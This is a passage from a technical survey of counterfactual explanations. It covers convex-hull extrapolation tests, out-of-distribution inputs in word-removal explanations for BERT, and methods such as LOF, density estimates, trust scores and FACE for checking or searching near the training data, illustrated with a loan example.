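Critics have called the hull test both too lenient and too strict. Philip Schrodt argued that it can be too lenient because a point in a hole inside the hull may be further from the data than a point just outside the hull. King and Zeng had already mentioned such cases but considered them rare, since the space outside the hull is vastly larger than any hole. They recommended the Gower distance as a safeguard. Their argument about rarity is weaker for counterfactual explanations, because a search for an approval near a real applicant covers only part of the space and can easily stop in a hole between two groups of borrowers. Schrodt also pointed out that outliers affect the hull. A single borrower with an income of 500 would stretch it over a wide empty area, so King and Zeng assume that researchers have removed outliers first.

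Sambanis and Doyle found the test too strict. They claimed that with 122 cases and 11 variables no counterfactual would be inside the hull, so a failure would reflect only the size of the dataset. King and Zeng answered with data from a survey experiment. In the full sample of 942 people, 98.7% of the counterfactuals were inside the hull. In a random sample of 122 people the figure was 78.7%, and with 22 people it was still 50%. Whether a counterfactual is inside therefore depends on how the cases are arranged as well as how many there are.

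Sambanis and Michaelides proposed in 2008 to count a prediction as extrapolation only if the population behind the data could never produce the input. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied with a dataset whose only values are 0, 1 and 3. If a researcher assumes that these numbers come from a Poisson distribution, which allows every whole number from 0 upwards, 200 is a possible value and a prediction there does not count as extrapolation. If the researcher assumes a normal distribution, every number is possible, so no prediction counts as extrapolation. King and Zeng conceded that their tests may be too conservative for the rare researcher who knows the population and the correct formula.

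Later statisticians have taken a similar view of what counts as extrapolation. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) starts from the population definition but calls it too restrictive in practice, because estimation is also difficult in regions where the population can have cases but the sample has few or none. Researchers in environmental health still use the hull. *Everything all at once* (2025) applies it to exposure to seven pesticides and adds a measure of how much of the path from an observed case to a hypothetical one lies outside the hull.

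The most damaging objection comes from Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), who argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 features, a new input almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data, even if it comes from the same source. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if the number of training points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and outside it if the number is smaller. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and even a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 features, one for each pixel.

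The share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images also falls as dimensions are added inside a trained network. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of the 512 numbers that an image classifier computes from a picture before its final step. With 10 of these numbers, between 90% and 95% of the test images were inside the hull, depending on the dataset. With 30, the shares for the three datasets were 14%, 0% and 1%. Since image classifiers nevertheless perform very well on new images, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a prediction is right, and they call for better definitions of interpolation and extrapolation.

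Staying near the data is still necessary. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric result but disputes what it implies. Suppose the training points lie along a curved line. A new point on the curve between two of them can fall outside the convex hull of the training points, because the straight line joining its neighbours passes to one side of it. It is still an ordinary case, since it lies between its neighbours along the curve. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in a classifier's last hidden layer. Eight numbers or fewer were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in this compressed space almost all the test images were inside the hull of the training images.

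With 16 numbers, about half of the test images were outside the hull, so the two criteria could be compared. Distance to the nearest training image predicted the classifier's mistakes more reliably than hull membership did. Images far from the training data were more likely to be misclassified even inside the hull, and images just outside it were usually classified correctly. The experiments used small networks and two standard image collections, and some distance measures failed for the weakest networks. Still, the results support King and Zeng's argument about distance more than their argument for treating the hull as a boundary. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) likewise notes that predictions tend to be more accurate near an existing case in a densely sampled region.

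The hull remains informative for tables with few features, such as the loan data, but even a small number of features doesn't guarantee that new cases will fall inside it. Yousefzadeh and Cao found a considerable share of new cases outside the hull in a dataset with only 23 features and more than a million training cases. They also warn that a case outside the hull isn't necessarily out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the process behind the training data would be expected to produce. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) states that the hull may be too conservative for data with many features, and describes an enlarged hull that other researchers have proposed. For images and text, nearly everything falls outside the original hull, including ordinary photographs and sentences, so the test can't distinguish bad alternatives from good ones.

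### Removing words from a text

Text provides an especially clear example of what a neural network does without relevant training data. An explanation might be that the model would have classified a review as positive without the word "dull". Many feature-importance scores depend on counterfactuals like this, since they measure how far the model's confidence falls when a word is missing. To produce them, a program has to give the model an input without the word, and the usual substitutes never occurred in the training data.

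Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a simple case in which BERT, a widely used language model, is trained to label single dictionary words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a program replaces the word with the mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. Because each input is one word, every explanation compares the model's prediction for that word with its prediction for the mask token alone. No training example paired the mask token with a label, so the model's prediction for it must come mainly from other sources, such as the network's design, the training settings and its random initial weights.

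Suppose two training runs differ only in their random starting weights, and both models give the word "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the first model gives the mask token 0.9, replacing "good" with the mask token lowers the probability by 0.05, and the word looks unimportant. If the second gives the mask token 0.2, the drop is 0.75 and the word looks decisive, even though both models learned the same thing about "good". The same problem arises in King and Zeng's example, where the difference comes from the choice between two formulas instead of random starting weights.

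BERT saw the mask token during its original training, when it learned to guess hidden words. But that taught it nothing directly about whether a hidden word is positive or negative, and Hase and colleagues count the token as out-of-distribution for the later task. They call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because people expect an explanation to show what the model learned to treat as evidence, while these explanations partly reflect accidents of training.

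Hase and colleagues then compared five ways to remove words. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and judging how two sentences relate logically (SNLI). They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured accuracy. They reasoned that if removing the same words lowers accuracy more under one method than another, that method produces inputs less like the model's training data.

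| Method | What the model receives | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The text, with the word blocked from affecting the rest | Among the two best |
| Mask token | The special symbol in place of the word | Among the two best |
| Slicing out | A shorter text without the word | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the numbers that represent the word | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
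| Marginalising | Versions with likely words filled in by a language model, with the predictions combined | Often more than 10 points below the best |

The last row is surprising because filled-in words produce the most natural text. Two features of the experiment may partly explain it. The researchers took a majority vote over ten random removals per text for the other methods, but used only one removal for marginalising because it was so slow. A natural replacement can also change the meaning. If the language model replaces "dull" with "brilliant", a positive prediction is not evidence that the text confused the classifier. Accuracy is therefore a doubtful measure of strangeness for marginalising, though it is a reasonable one for the four methods that leave the gap empty.

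Hase and colleagues' remedy is to include texts with missing words in the training data, which they call Counterfactual Training. Each training batch includes a second copy of every text, with most of its words removed at random and the original label attached. This improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. On complete texts, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, with results ranging from a loss of 1.46 points to a gain of 0.06.

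Retraining also affected how good the explanations appeared. The researchers used random search to pick out important words in a task of answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Removing those words lowered the confidence of normally trained models by about 56 percentage points, but that of the retrained models by only 32. Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the strangeness of the inputs, which makes it easier to find words whose removal drives confidence towards 0 or 1. They don't claim to have completely removed the influence of starting weights. Retraining also produces a new model, so it can't fix an explanation of a decision the old model already made.

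Later work has confirmed the problem in other kinds of data and found a correction that needs less computation. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier changed its prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, the errors tended towards "healthy". They also measured such shifts in models for medical text and tables. For two of the tables, using a model's built-in support for missing values made the shift worse.

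Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a small linear correction to its output scores, fitted so that the prediction for an incomplete input matches the model's prediction for the complete one. This was often more effective than retraining, though retraining did best on the brain scans. The result suggests that much of the distortion is a regular shift in the outputs, which is easier to undo than one might expect from Hase and colleagues' argument. But the correction only trains the combined system to reproduce the original predictions, whether right or wrong, and adds no recorded outcomes.

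The advice on how to remove words doesn't apply to every language model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested Gemma, which was trained to predict the next word instead of filling in hidden ones. They flagged a text as out-of-distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original reviews. For a version trained to follow general instructions, they flagged 93% to 99% of texts with mask tokens and 63% to 81% of those with attention masking, one of the two best methods for BERT. When a second language model rewrote the missing parts fluently, they flagged 1% to 11%.

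For a version of Gemma trained to classify the reviews, hardly any texts exceeded the threshold, whatever the method. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret this as resilience, but they also cite evidence that such training erodes the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect unusual text. The low rate is therefore poor evidence that the texts were similar to the model's training data.

### What an odd input can still show

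One possible objection is that an explanation of a model only has to be true of that model. Hase and colleagues accept this. Earlier critics argued that when removing a word lowers a model's confidence, nobody can tell whether the cause is the lost information or the input being unlike the training data. Hase and colleagues reply that this ambiguity doesn't arise for a single trained model, because changing the input changed that model's prediction, and training on such inputs would produce a different model.

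A claim about the model's output therefore holds however far the input is from the training data. If the network approves an applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 12, then "with these figures, the model would have approved you" is true. Such claims can also be useful. A hospital that sometimes receives incomplete scans needs to know that its classifier tends to label them healthy, even if this tendency is an accident of training.

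The approval is weak evidence about what the model learned from past repayments, because another network could fit the same loans equally well and refuse the same alternative. The claim about what the model learned might still be true, but it needs other support. The evidence weakens gradually as the alternative moves further from the training data. An income of 50 with a debt of 20 is close to real borrowers, so a prediction there deserves more trust than one for an income of 120.

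The two parts of the world claim are not equally well supported. The bank's model will approve the applicant if she reaches the stated figures, the rest of her file matches the alternative, and the bank still uses the same model. But that approval gives her little reason to think she would then be a safer borrower.

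## Testing whether training data support an alternative

The convex hull and Gower distance tests do not use data on whether past borrowers repaid. The learning claim depends on those recorded outcomes, and several other tests can use them. After running the model to confirm that the alternative is valid, it makes sense to start with the simplest of these tests.

### Distance to cases with the target answer

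The first test finds the k training cases with the target answer that are closest to the alternative, and averages their distances:

s(x') = (1/k) · Σ d(x', x_i)

A large value means that the model had no similar cases with that answer to learn from.

Call the loan applicant's two alternatives candidate A (an income of 50 and a debt of 20) and candidate B (40 and 12). Suppose that the bank's records now contain a different set of borrowers from those in the previous section, and that only five have the answer "approve". The distances below add up the differences in income and debt after dividing them by their MADs, 10 and 4:

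| Approved case (income, debt) | Distance from A (50, 20) | Distance from B (40, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 42, 11 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| 41, 12 | 2.90 | 0.10 |
| 45, 12 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 60, 15 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 62, 18 | 1.70 | 3.70 |
| Mean of the three nearest | 2.15 | 0.35 |

With this scaling, A is closer than B to the applicant but about six times as far from the approved cases. A is also further from those cases in unscaled thousands, with a mean distance of 14, compared with 3 for B.

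The test has no built-in cut-off. A catalogue of explanation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists two ways to put such distances on a common scale. One divides by the average distance between random pairs of cases in the data, and the other by the distance between the original input and the alternative. With the second method, an alternative can score better just because it is further from the original input.

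The test also does not use cases with other answers. If fifty borrowers with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 had defaulted, B would still score 0.35.

### Local outlier factor

A single distance cut-off works badly when some groups of cases are more tightly packed than others. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and one stray point just outside the tight cluster. If the stray point is closer to its cluster than the points in the loose cluster are to each other, no cut-off can flag it without also flagging ordinary points in the loose cluster.

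Their local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. The calculation has three steps:

reach(p, o) = max{ distance from o to its k-th nearest neighbour, d(p, o) }

lrd(p) = 1 / (mean of reach(p, o) over the k nearest neighbours o of p)

LOF(p) = mean of lrd(o) / lrd(p) over the same neighbours

The first step replaces very short distances with a typical local one, so chance differences between close points have little effect. The second turns the average distance into a local density. The third divides the neighbours' densities by the point's own. Deep inside a cluster, the LOF is close to 1, and a value well above 1 means the point is more isolated than its neighbours. Guerrero and Rojas discard any alternative with a LOF above 1.5, a common cut-off. The software library scikit-learn reverses the sign, so its equivalent cut-off is −1.5.

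LOF's main failure comes from comparing a point only with its neighbours. With k = 2 and the five approved cases, B has a LOF of 0.93 and A has a LOF of 1.00, so both look ordinary. A looks ordinary because its two nearest approved cases, (62, 18) and (60, 15), are as isolated as it is. Five cases are too few to use LOF seriously, but the same failure can occur in a large dataset wherever the nearest cases are scattered.

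LOF scores also depend on which points the program uses as neighbours. *FCx* (2026) computes LOF within the set of generated alternatives. A group of alternatives close together in an empty region would then get scores near 1, even with no training cases near them. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, object that LOF ignores class labels. Its usual form does, but according to DFKI's catalogue, an analyst can compute it using only cases with the target answer.

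### Density within the target class

A density estimate says how thickly the cases of one class are packed around the alternative. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use a version based on nearest neighbours:

density(x') = k / (n · v · r^D)

Here n is the number of cases in the class, r is the distance from x' to the k-th nearest of them, D is the number of features, and v is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions. The formula divides the share of cases inside the ball of radius r around x' by the volume of that ball. A low density means few approved borrowers resemble the alternative. Kernel density estimation, a common substitute, places a small bump over every training case and adds up their heights at x'.

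In the loan example, the third-nearest approved case is 2.5 from A and 0.5 from B. With two features, the density at B is 5² = 25 times the density at A. With ten features and the same distances, the ratio would be 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, so a ratio of densities means little unless the reader knows the number of features.

Estimates also become unreliable as features are added. Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in locating the dense region of a class. With two features, an analyst needs at least 16 times as many cases to halve that limit, and with ten, at least a million times as many. The analyst needs fewer if the cases lie near a surface with few dimensions, because the limit then depends on the number of dimensions of the surface instead of the number of features.

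For images, researchers train neural networks to estimate density. One kind, the normalising flow, is a reversible function that turns each image x into a point z whose distribution is a simple bell curve in many dimensions. The log-likelihood of the image, meaning the logarithm of the density that the model assigns to it, has two parts:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The first is the density of z under the bell curve, and the second corrects for how much the function stretches space around x. One would expect pictures unlike the training images to get low values.

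Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that generative models can assign higher likelihood to images unlike their training data than to new images from the same collection. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. A flow trained on pictures of clothing gave 2.96 for new clothing and 1.83 for handwritten digits. Two other kinds of generative model behaved in the same way. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to animals and vehicles.

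The stretching term accounted for the high likelihood of the house numbers, but flows that stretch space equally everywhere had the same problem. A more general explanation comes from *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021). Let P be the distribution of the training images, Q the distribution of the foreign ones and p the model. The average log-likelihood of P minus that of Q is

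KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and the entropy H measures how varied the distribution is. For a well-fitted model, KL is small for the training images and large for the foreign images, which pushes the difference in the expected direction. But if the foreign images are much simpler than the training images, H(Q) − H(P) can be negative enough to reverse the sign of the difference.

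This can happen even with a perfect model. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but nobody would expect to see it. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed comparing an input's likelihood with the usual values for training data, and flagging the input if its likelihood is too high or too low. This method detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

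The finding still holds for images. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, list more than a dozen attempts to explain or correct it and add their own. They compare each image with stored training images, add more noise the less it resembles them, and then compute the likelihood. This restored the expected order on ten pairs of datasets. It worked about equally well when they gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength, without the image, which suggests that the comparison with stored images accounted for most of the improvement. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises earlier corrections for relying on one or a few numbers derived from the overall likelihood. The practical danger for counterfactual explanations is that an alternative image that has merely lost detail could get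 a higher likelihood than a real photograph.

Likelihood scores are much more reliable for tables than for images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ran a simple flow and 13 other detectors on 47 tables. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random normal case as more normal than a random anomaly. The flow had the best average, 0.86, and LOF averaged 0.82. Kim and colleagues attribute the flow's performance to tables having fewer features than images, with weaker correlations between them. On one table, called yeast, the flow ranked anomalies as more normal more than half the time. They don't count this as a reversal because they require most other detectors to do clearly better on the same table, and most of them also failed on yeast. An analyst with a similar table would still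 get a misleading score.

### Autoencoder reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Its designers train it on ordinary cases, expecting it to rebuild unusual ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the D features of x' and those of the rebuilt version x̂:

error(x') = (1/D) · Σ (x'_j − x̂_j)²

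A high error suggests that the alternative breaks the patterns in the training data. A low error is much weaker evidence. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. Suppose the data have two features that are equal in every training case, so all the points lie on a diagonal line. The autoencoder needs only one number to record a position along the line, so it can perfectly rebuild every training case and also a point a thousand times further along the line.

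If every borrower at the bank had a debt of half their income, an autoencoder could likewise learn that ratio and reconstruct an income of 500 with a debt of 250 without error, even if nobody in the data earned more than 90. It could also reconstruct cases in a gap between two groups of borrowers. Bouman and Heskes found both kinds of failure in trained non-linear networks, on artificial tabular data as well as real images. Reconstruction error is useful for detecting strange combinations of values, but it can miss an alternative that fits the usual pattern and lies in a region without training data.

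Some researchers train one autoencoder per class and check whether the target class's autoencoder reconstructs the alternative better. Delaney and colleagues left this measure out of their comparison, partly because ten digits would require ten autoencoders, and good autoencoders are even harder to train for complex colour images.

### Trust scores and Monte Carlo dropout

The trust score, which Jiang and colleagues introduced, takes account of the cases that the first test ignores. It divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the class that the model predicted, which for a valid alternative is the target:

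trust(x') = d(x', nearest other class) / d(x', target class)

Before measuring distances, the program can remove the most isolated cases from each class so that a single outlier doesn't decide the result. A score of 1 means the alternative is equally far from both classes. A lower score means it is closer to cases from a class the model didn't predict, so the prediction may be unreliable.

On five small datasets, trust scores identified correct and incorrect predictions more precisely than the models' own confidence did. On image datasets, the improvement was small or absent, and Jiang and colleagues describe their result on photographs from 100 classes as essentially negative. Their theory links a high score to agreement with the best possible classifier for the data. Even that classifier makes mistakes where the classes overlap, so a high score doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

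The trust score is a ratio, so it also doesn't show how far an alternative is from the data. Candidate A is 1.7 from the nearest approved case. If the nearest refusal were 3.4 away, A would have a trust score of 2, the same as an alternative 0.1 from the nearest approved case and 0.2 from the nearest refusal. For alternatives very far from the data, the two distances become nearly equal and the score approaches 1, which is also the score of an ordinary borderline case.

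Delaney and colleagues were the first to propose trust scores for judging counterfactual explanations, and they combined them with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in a network. The Monte Carlo version leaves it on afterwards and runs the network T times on the same input, with different units off each time:

p(target | x') ≈ (1/T) · Σ p_t(target | x')

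A low average, or a wide spread among the T results, means that the prediction depends on which units are active. The method takes little compute because it needs no retraining, but it works only for networks with dropout layers. All T results come from the weights of a single training run, so they can match even when no training data support the answer.

Delaney and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on images of clothing. It classified a pair of trousers as a 7 with 99.2% confidence, but the prediction's trust score was only 0.91. Images that the local outlier factor (LOF) method flagged as out-of-distribution had an average trust score of 0.97, compared with 1.32 for the others.

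They then explained the network's 107 mistakes on digits by searching for alternatives that it would classify correctly, using 100 dropout runs per image:

| Source of the alternative | Average probability under dropout | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter's loss | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| Search guided by an autoencoder and typical examples of each class | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Nearest training image of another class | 0.93 | 1.18 |

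The second method minimises reconstruction error as part of its search, yet its images were often blurry and had the lowest scores. The third retrieves a real training image. This partly guarantees its good result, because the trust score measures closeness to training images and the network had already learned from them. The retrieved image is well supported by the training data, but it usually differs from the original in many pixels. Delaney and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested which scores match people's sense of what looks out of place.

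### Connection to a correctly predicted case

None of these tests accounts for the decision boundary. A model can have a small pocket of approvals that is surrounded by refusals and contains no approved borrower. An alternative in this pocket may still be close to real approved cases beyond the refusals, even though the pocket is an accident of training.

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call an alternative justified if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model correctly assigns to the target class. The path may bend but must not cross the decision boundary, so the model predicts the target class at every point on it. A borrower who defaulted but whom the model would approve cannot justify an alternative, because the model classifies that case incorrectly. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), a shorter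 discussion of the same idea, defines connection without requiring the training case to be correctly classified.

A program can't check every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues use a chain of points. Each point must be less than a small distance ε from the next, and the model must give the target answer for all of them. If ε is too large, the chain can skip a thin region where the model gives a different answer.

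Their local risk procedure searches for unjustified alternatives around an original input x:

1. It finds the nearest training case that the model correctly assigns to another class, and draws a ball around x that just reaches this case.
2. It samples many random points in the ball, runs the model on them, and keeps those with the same prediction as the training case.
3. It sets ε to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest sampled neighbour, and groups the kept points that chains of this step size can connect. The group that includes the training case is justified.
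4. For the remaining groups, it extends the search to the next nearest correct training case, samples the new shell, and tries to connect them again. It repeats this until every group has either joined a training case or stopped growing. Groups still unconnected when the training cases run out count as unjustified.

The result is the share of alternatives sampled in the original ball that are unjustified. The sample has to be dense because a small pocket can fall between the sampled points.

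Laugel and colleagues applied this to four small datasets, using random forests and, on one of them, also a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. Where more than 25% of the nearby alternatives were unjustified, they ran three search methods, including their own Growing Spheres, and checked the alternatives that these returned:

| Data and model | Test cases with unjustified alternatives nearby | Average unjustified share nearby | Justified share of returned alternatives in high-risk cases |
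|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7.0% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% | 84–100% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% | 93–100% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94–98% |

Between 29% and 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified alternative nearby, but a search would not necessarily return it. On the recidivism data, where unjustified alternatives were most common, at least 94% of the alternatives returned were justified, even in high-risk cases.

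The lowest figure, 63%, comes from the iris data and is hard to reconcile with the average unjustified share there. If the average were 0.05%, at most one case in 500 could have a share above 25%, but the dataset has only 150 flowers. The average may instead be 5%, written as the fraction 0.05, but the 63% would still be based on only a few flowers.

The experiments didn't include neural networks, images or text, so the percentages can't be carried over to them. In a follow-up, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning*, Laugel and colleagues found that the risk depends heavily on the learning algorithm and that search methods can reduce it by returning alternatives further from the original input.

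Passing the test is weak evidence of support. One training case is enough to justify a whole region, so if a model has memorised a single unusual borrower who repaid, every alternative in the region around that borrower passes. Laugel and colleagues also mention ongoing experiments in which adversarial examples appeared to satisfy their definition.

With a linear classifier, every valid alternative passes the connection test, provided that the model classifies at least one training case of the target class correctly. The approved inputs all lie on one side of a straight boundary, so a straight line between any of them and an approved borrower stays on that side. Suppose that the loan formula held for all incomes and debts. An applicant with an income of 5,000 and a debt of 300 would be approved, and a straight path would connect her to the borrower with an income of 62 and a debt of 18. The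 alternative would count as justified even though its scaled distance from the nearest approved case is more than 500. Candidate A passes as well, so the connection test can't replace the first test, in which A had much less support than B.

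## Searching only where there are data

A bank that discards an alternative because the training data don't support it still owes the applicant an explanation. Its engineers can avoid having to discard alternatives by searching only where there are training data, instead of checking for support afterwards.

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* that nothing keeps the usual search near the data. For a linear model, minimising a squared penalty plus a squared distance is the same as finding the most probable point under a bell curve. That curve depends on a prior, which describes where alternatives lie before the target answer is considered. The prior is centred on the original input and ignores which inputs are common. Williams and colleagues replace it with one that treats the original and the alternative as two related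 draws from the data distribution. When neither the target nor similarity carries any weight, their search returns ordinary cases, whereas the usual search accepts any point. They develop the idea mainly for data that follow a bell curve. Most other methods use the training cases directly or fit a separate model to them.

### Real cases and adapted ones

The simplest method returns the nearest training case with the target answer. Of the five approved borrowers in the previous section, the nearest to the applicant (income 40, debt 20) has an income of 41 and a debt of 12. The scaled distance is 2.1, compared with 1.0 for "10 more income", but the bank has lent to someone with exactly this income and debt.

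In a table with many features, the nearest approved borrower usually differs from the applicant in almost all of them. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a counterfactual case good if it differs in at most two features. They compared cases from different classes in 20 standard datasets, and in nearly every dataset fewer than 1% of the pairs were good.

Their method reuses these rare pairs:

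1. The program lists all pairs of training cases that belong to different classes and differ in at most two features.
2. For a new case p, it finds the pair (x, x') in which x is most similar to p.
3. It copies p, but takes the one or two features in which x and x' differ from x'.
4. It runs the model on the result. If the answer hasn't changed, it tries the values of those features in p's nearest neighbours from the target class, one neighbour at a time.

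One of their examples concerns an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. A man who weighs 80 kg and drinks six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit, but the same man taking an hour and a half to drink them is under it. For a similar drinker, the program would copy the hour and a half from the second case and leave the drinker's other details unchanged.

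On five datasets, about 11% of cases had a good counterfactual in the data. Copying values from a similar pair raised the share to just over 40%, and trying the neighbours' values raised it to just under 94%. But Keane and Smyth didn't measure how close the new cases were to the training data. Although each value comes from a real case, the combination may be new. If the most similar pair consists of two 50-year-olds who differ only in income, the program could give a 22-year-old the income of the richer one.

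### Short steps through dense regions

An alternative can resemble approved borrowers and still be separated from the applicant by a gap in the data. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, therefore search for a route as well as a destination:

1. The program links any two training cases that are within a set distance of each other, unless the change between them is impossible, such as becoming younger.
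2. It gives each link a cost that rises with its length and falls with the density of the data at its midpoint. In their experiments the cost was −log(density) × length.
3. It marks the training cases that could serve as alternatives. The model must give them the target answer with enough confidence, and the data around them must be dense enough.
4. It finds the cheapest route from the original input to any of these cases with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

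Suppose a direct link has length 1.5 and crosses a region with a density of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its weight is 1.5 × 2.303 = 3.45. A detour of two links, each of length 1 and through a density of 0.5, has a total weight of 2 × 0.693 = 1.39, so the program takes the detour.

In the loan example, suppose the bank also has records of refused borrowers who earn 40 and owe 18, 16 or 14. With a maximum scaled step of 1, the program can pass through them to the approved borrower who earns 41 and owes 12. It can't reach the approved borrower who earns 62 and owes 18 if there are no cases in between. The route shows that people with the intermediate figures exist, but not that any of them moved from one set of figures to the next.

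On artificial data, the program found no alternative under strict settings, a good one under looser settings, and a bad one under still looser settings. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest starting with strict settings and relaxing them until the program finds an alternative. An applicant from a sparse region would tend to get an answer only under the loosest settings, so the bank should record which settings produced it.

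Storing the graph can also take a lot of memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that one common implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of cases, so its experiments used only a fraction of the data. For 30,000 borrowers, the full table of links has 900 million entries. Sampling the cases makes the table smaller, but may remove the few that connect a sparse region to the rest.

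### Search in a latent space

The latent space of an autoencoder is the set of all values that its compressed numbers can take. The decoder, the half of the network that rebuilds inputs, turns each point in this space into a complete input. A program can search this space instead of the original features:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to f(decode(z + δ)) = target

Here z is the compressed version of the original input and δ is the change to z. Because the decoder learned to rebuild training cases, small changes to z tend to produce realistic results.

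*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) introduced a method of this kind called C-CHVAE. It samples points within a growing radius of z, decodes them, and runs the classifier on each until its prediction changes. The autoencoder also receives the features that must stay fixed, such as age, and reconstructs the others to be consistent with them. A similar method, REVISE (Joshi and colleagues, 2019), uses gradient descent in the latent space and measures distance on the decoded input.

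The restriction can be severe. Suppose again that every borrower's debt is half their income, as the applicant's is, so that the autoencoder needs only one number to represent each borrower. The search can then only raise or lower income and debt together. Along this line the loan score is 0.03 × income − 2.0, so approval requires an income just above 66.7 and a debt of about 33.3. The scaled distance is 6.0, six times the unrestricted alternative's. The bank would tell the applicant about a case with 13,300 more debt, although reducing debt by 8,000 would have been enough on its own.

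The decoder can also produce points where there are no data, since the line continues past the last borrower. According to *TABCF* (2024), earlier latent-space methods round categorical features after each step, which biases the search towards one type of feature.

### A penalty for isolated alternatives

Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlowNet*, add a penalty based on the local outlier factor (LOF). They train a network to build alternatives step by step. It selects a feature, assigns it a new value, and then either stops or selects another. Training teaches it to produce alternatives more often the higher their reward, which is a product of four terms:

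reward = validity^a × closeness^b × plausibility^c × sparsity^d

The exponents set the importance of each term. The plausibility term is 1 for a LOF of 1 or less and falls to 0.61 at a LOF of 1.5, so an isolated alternative earns a lower reward but is not excluded. Rules about fixed features are stricter, because the program removes forbidden changes from the list of options at each step. The bank can add such rules without retraining the network.

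Furman and colleagues compared their method with C-CHVAE and with a version of DiCE that looks up nearby training cases in a search tree. Distance here covers numerical features only, and the isolation score is the median logarithm of the LOF. Lower is better for both:

| Dataset | Distance: CounterFlowNet | Distance: C-CHVAE | Distance: DiCE | Isolation: CounterFlowNet | Isolation: C-CHVAE | Isolation: DiCE |
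|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Bank marketing | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
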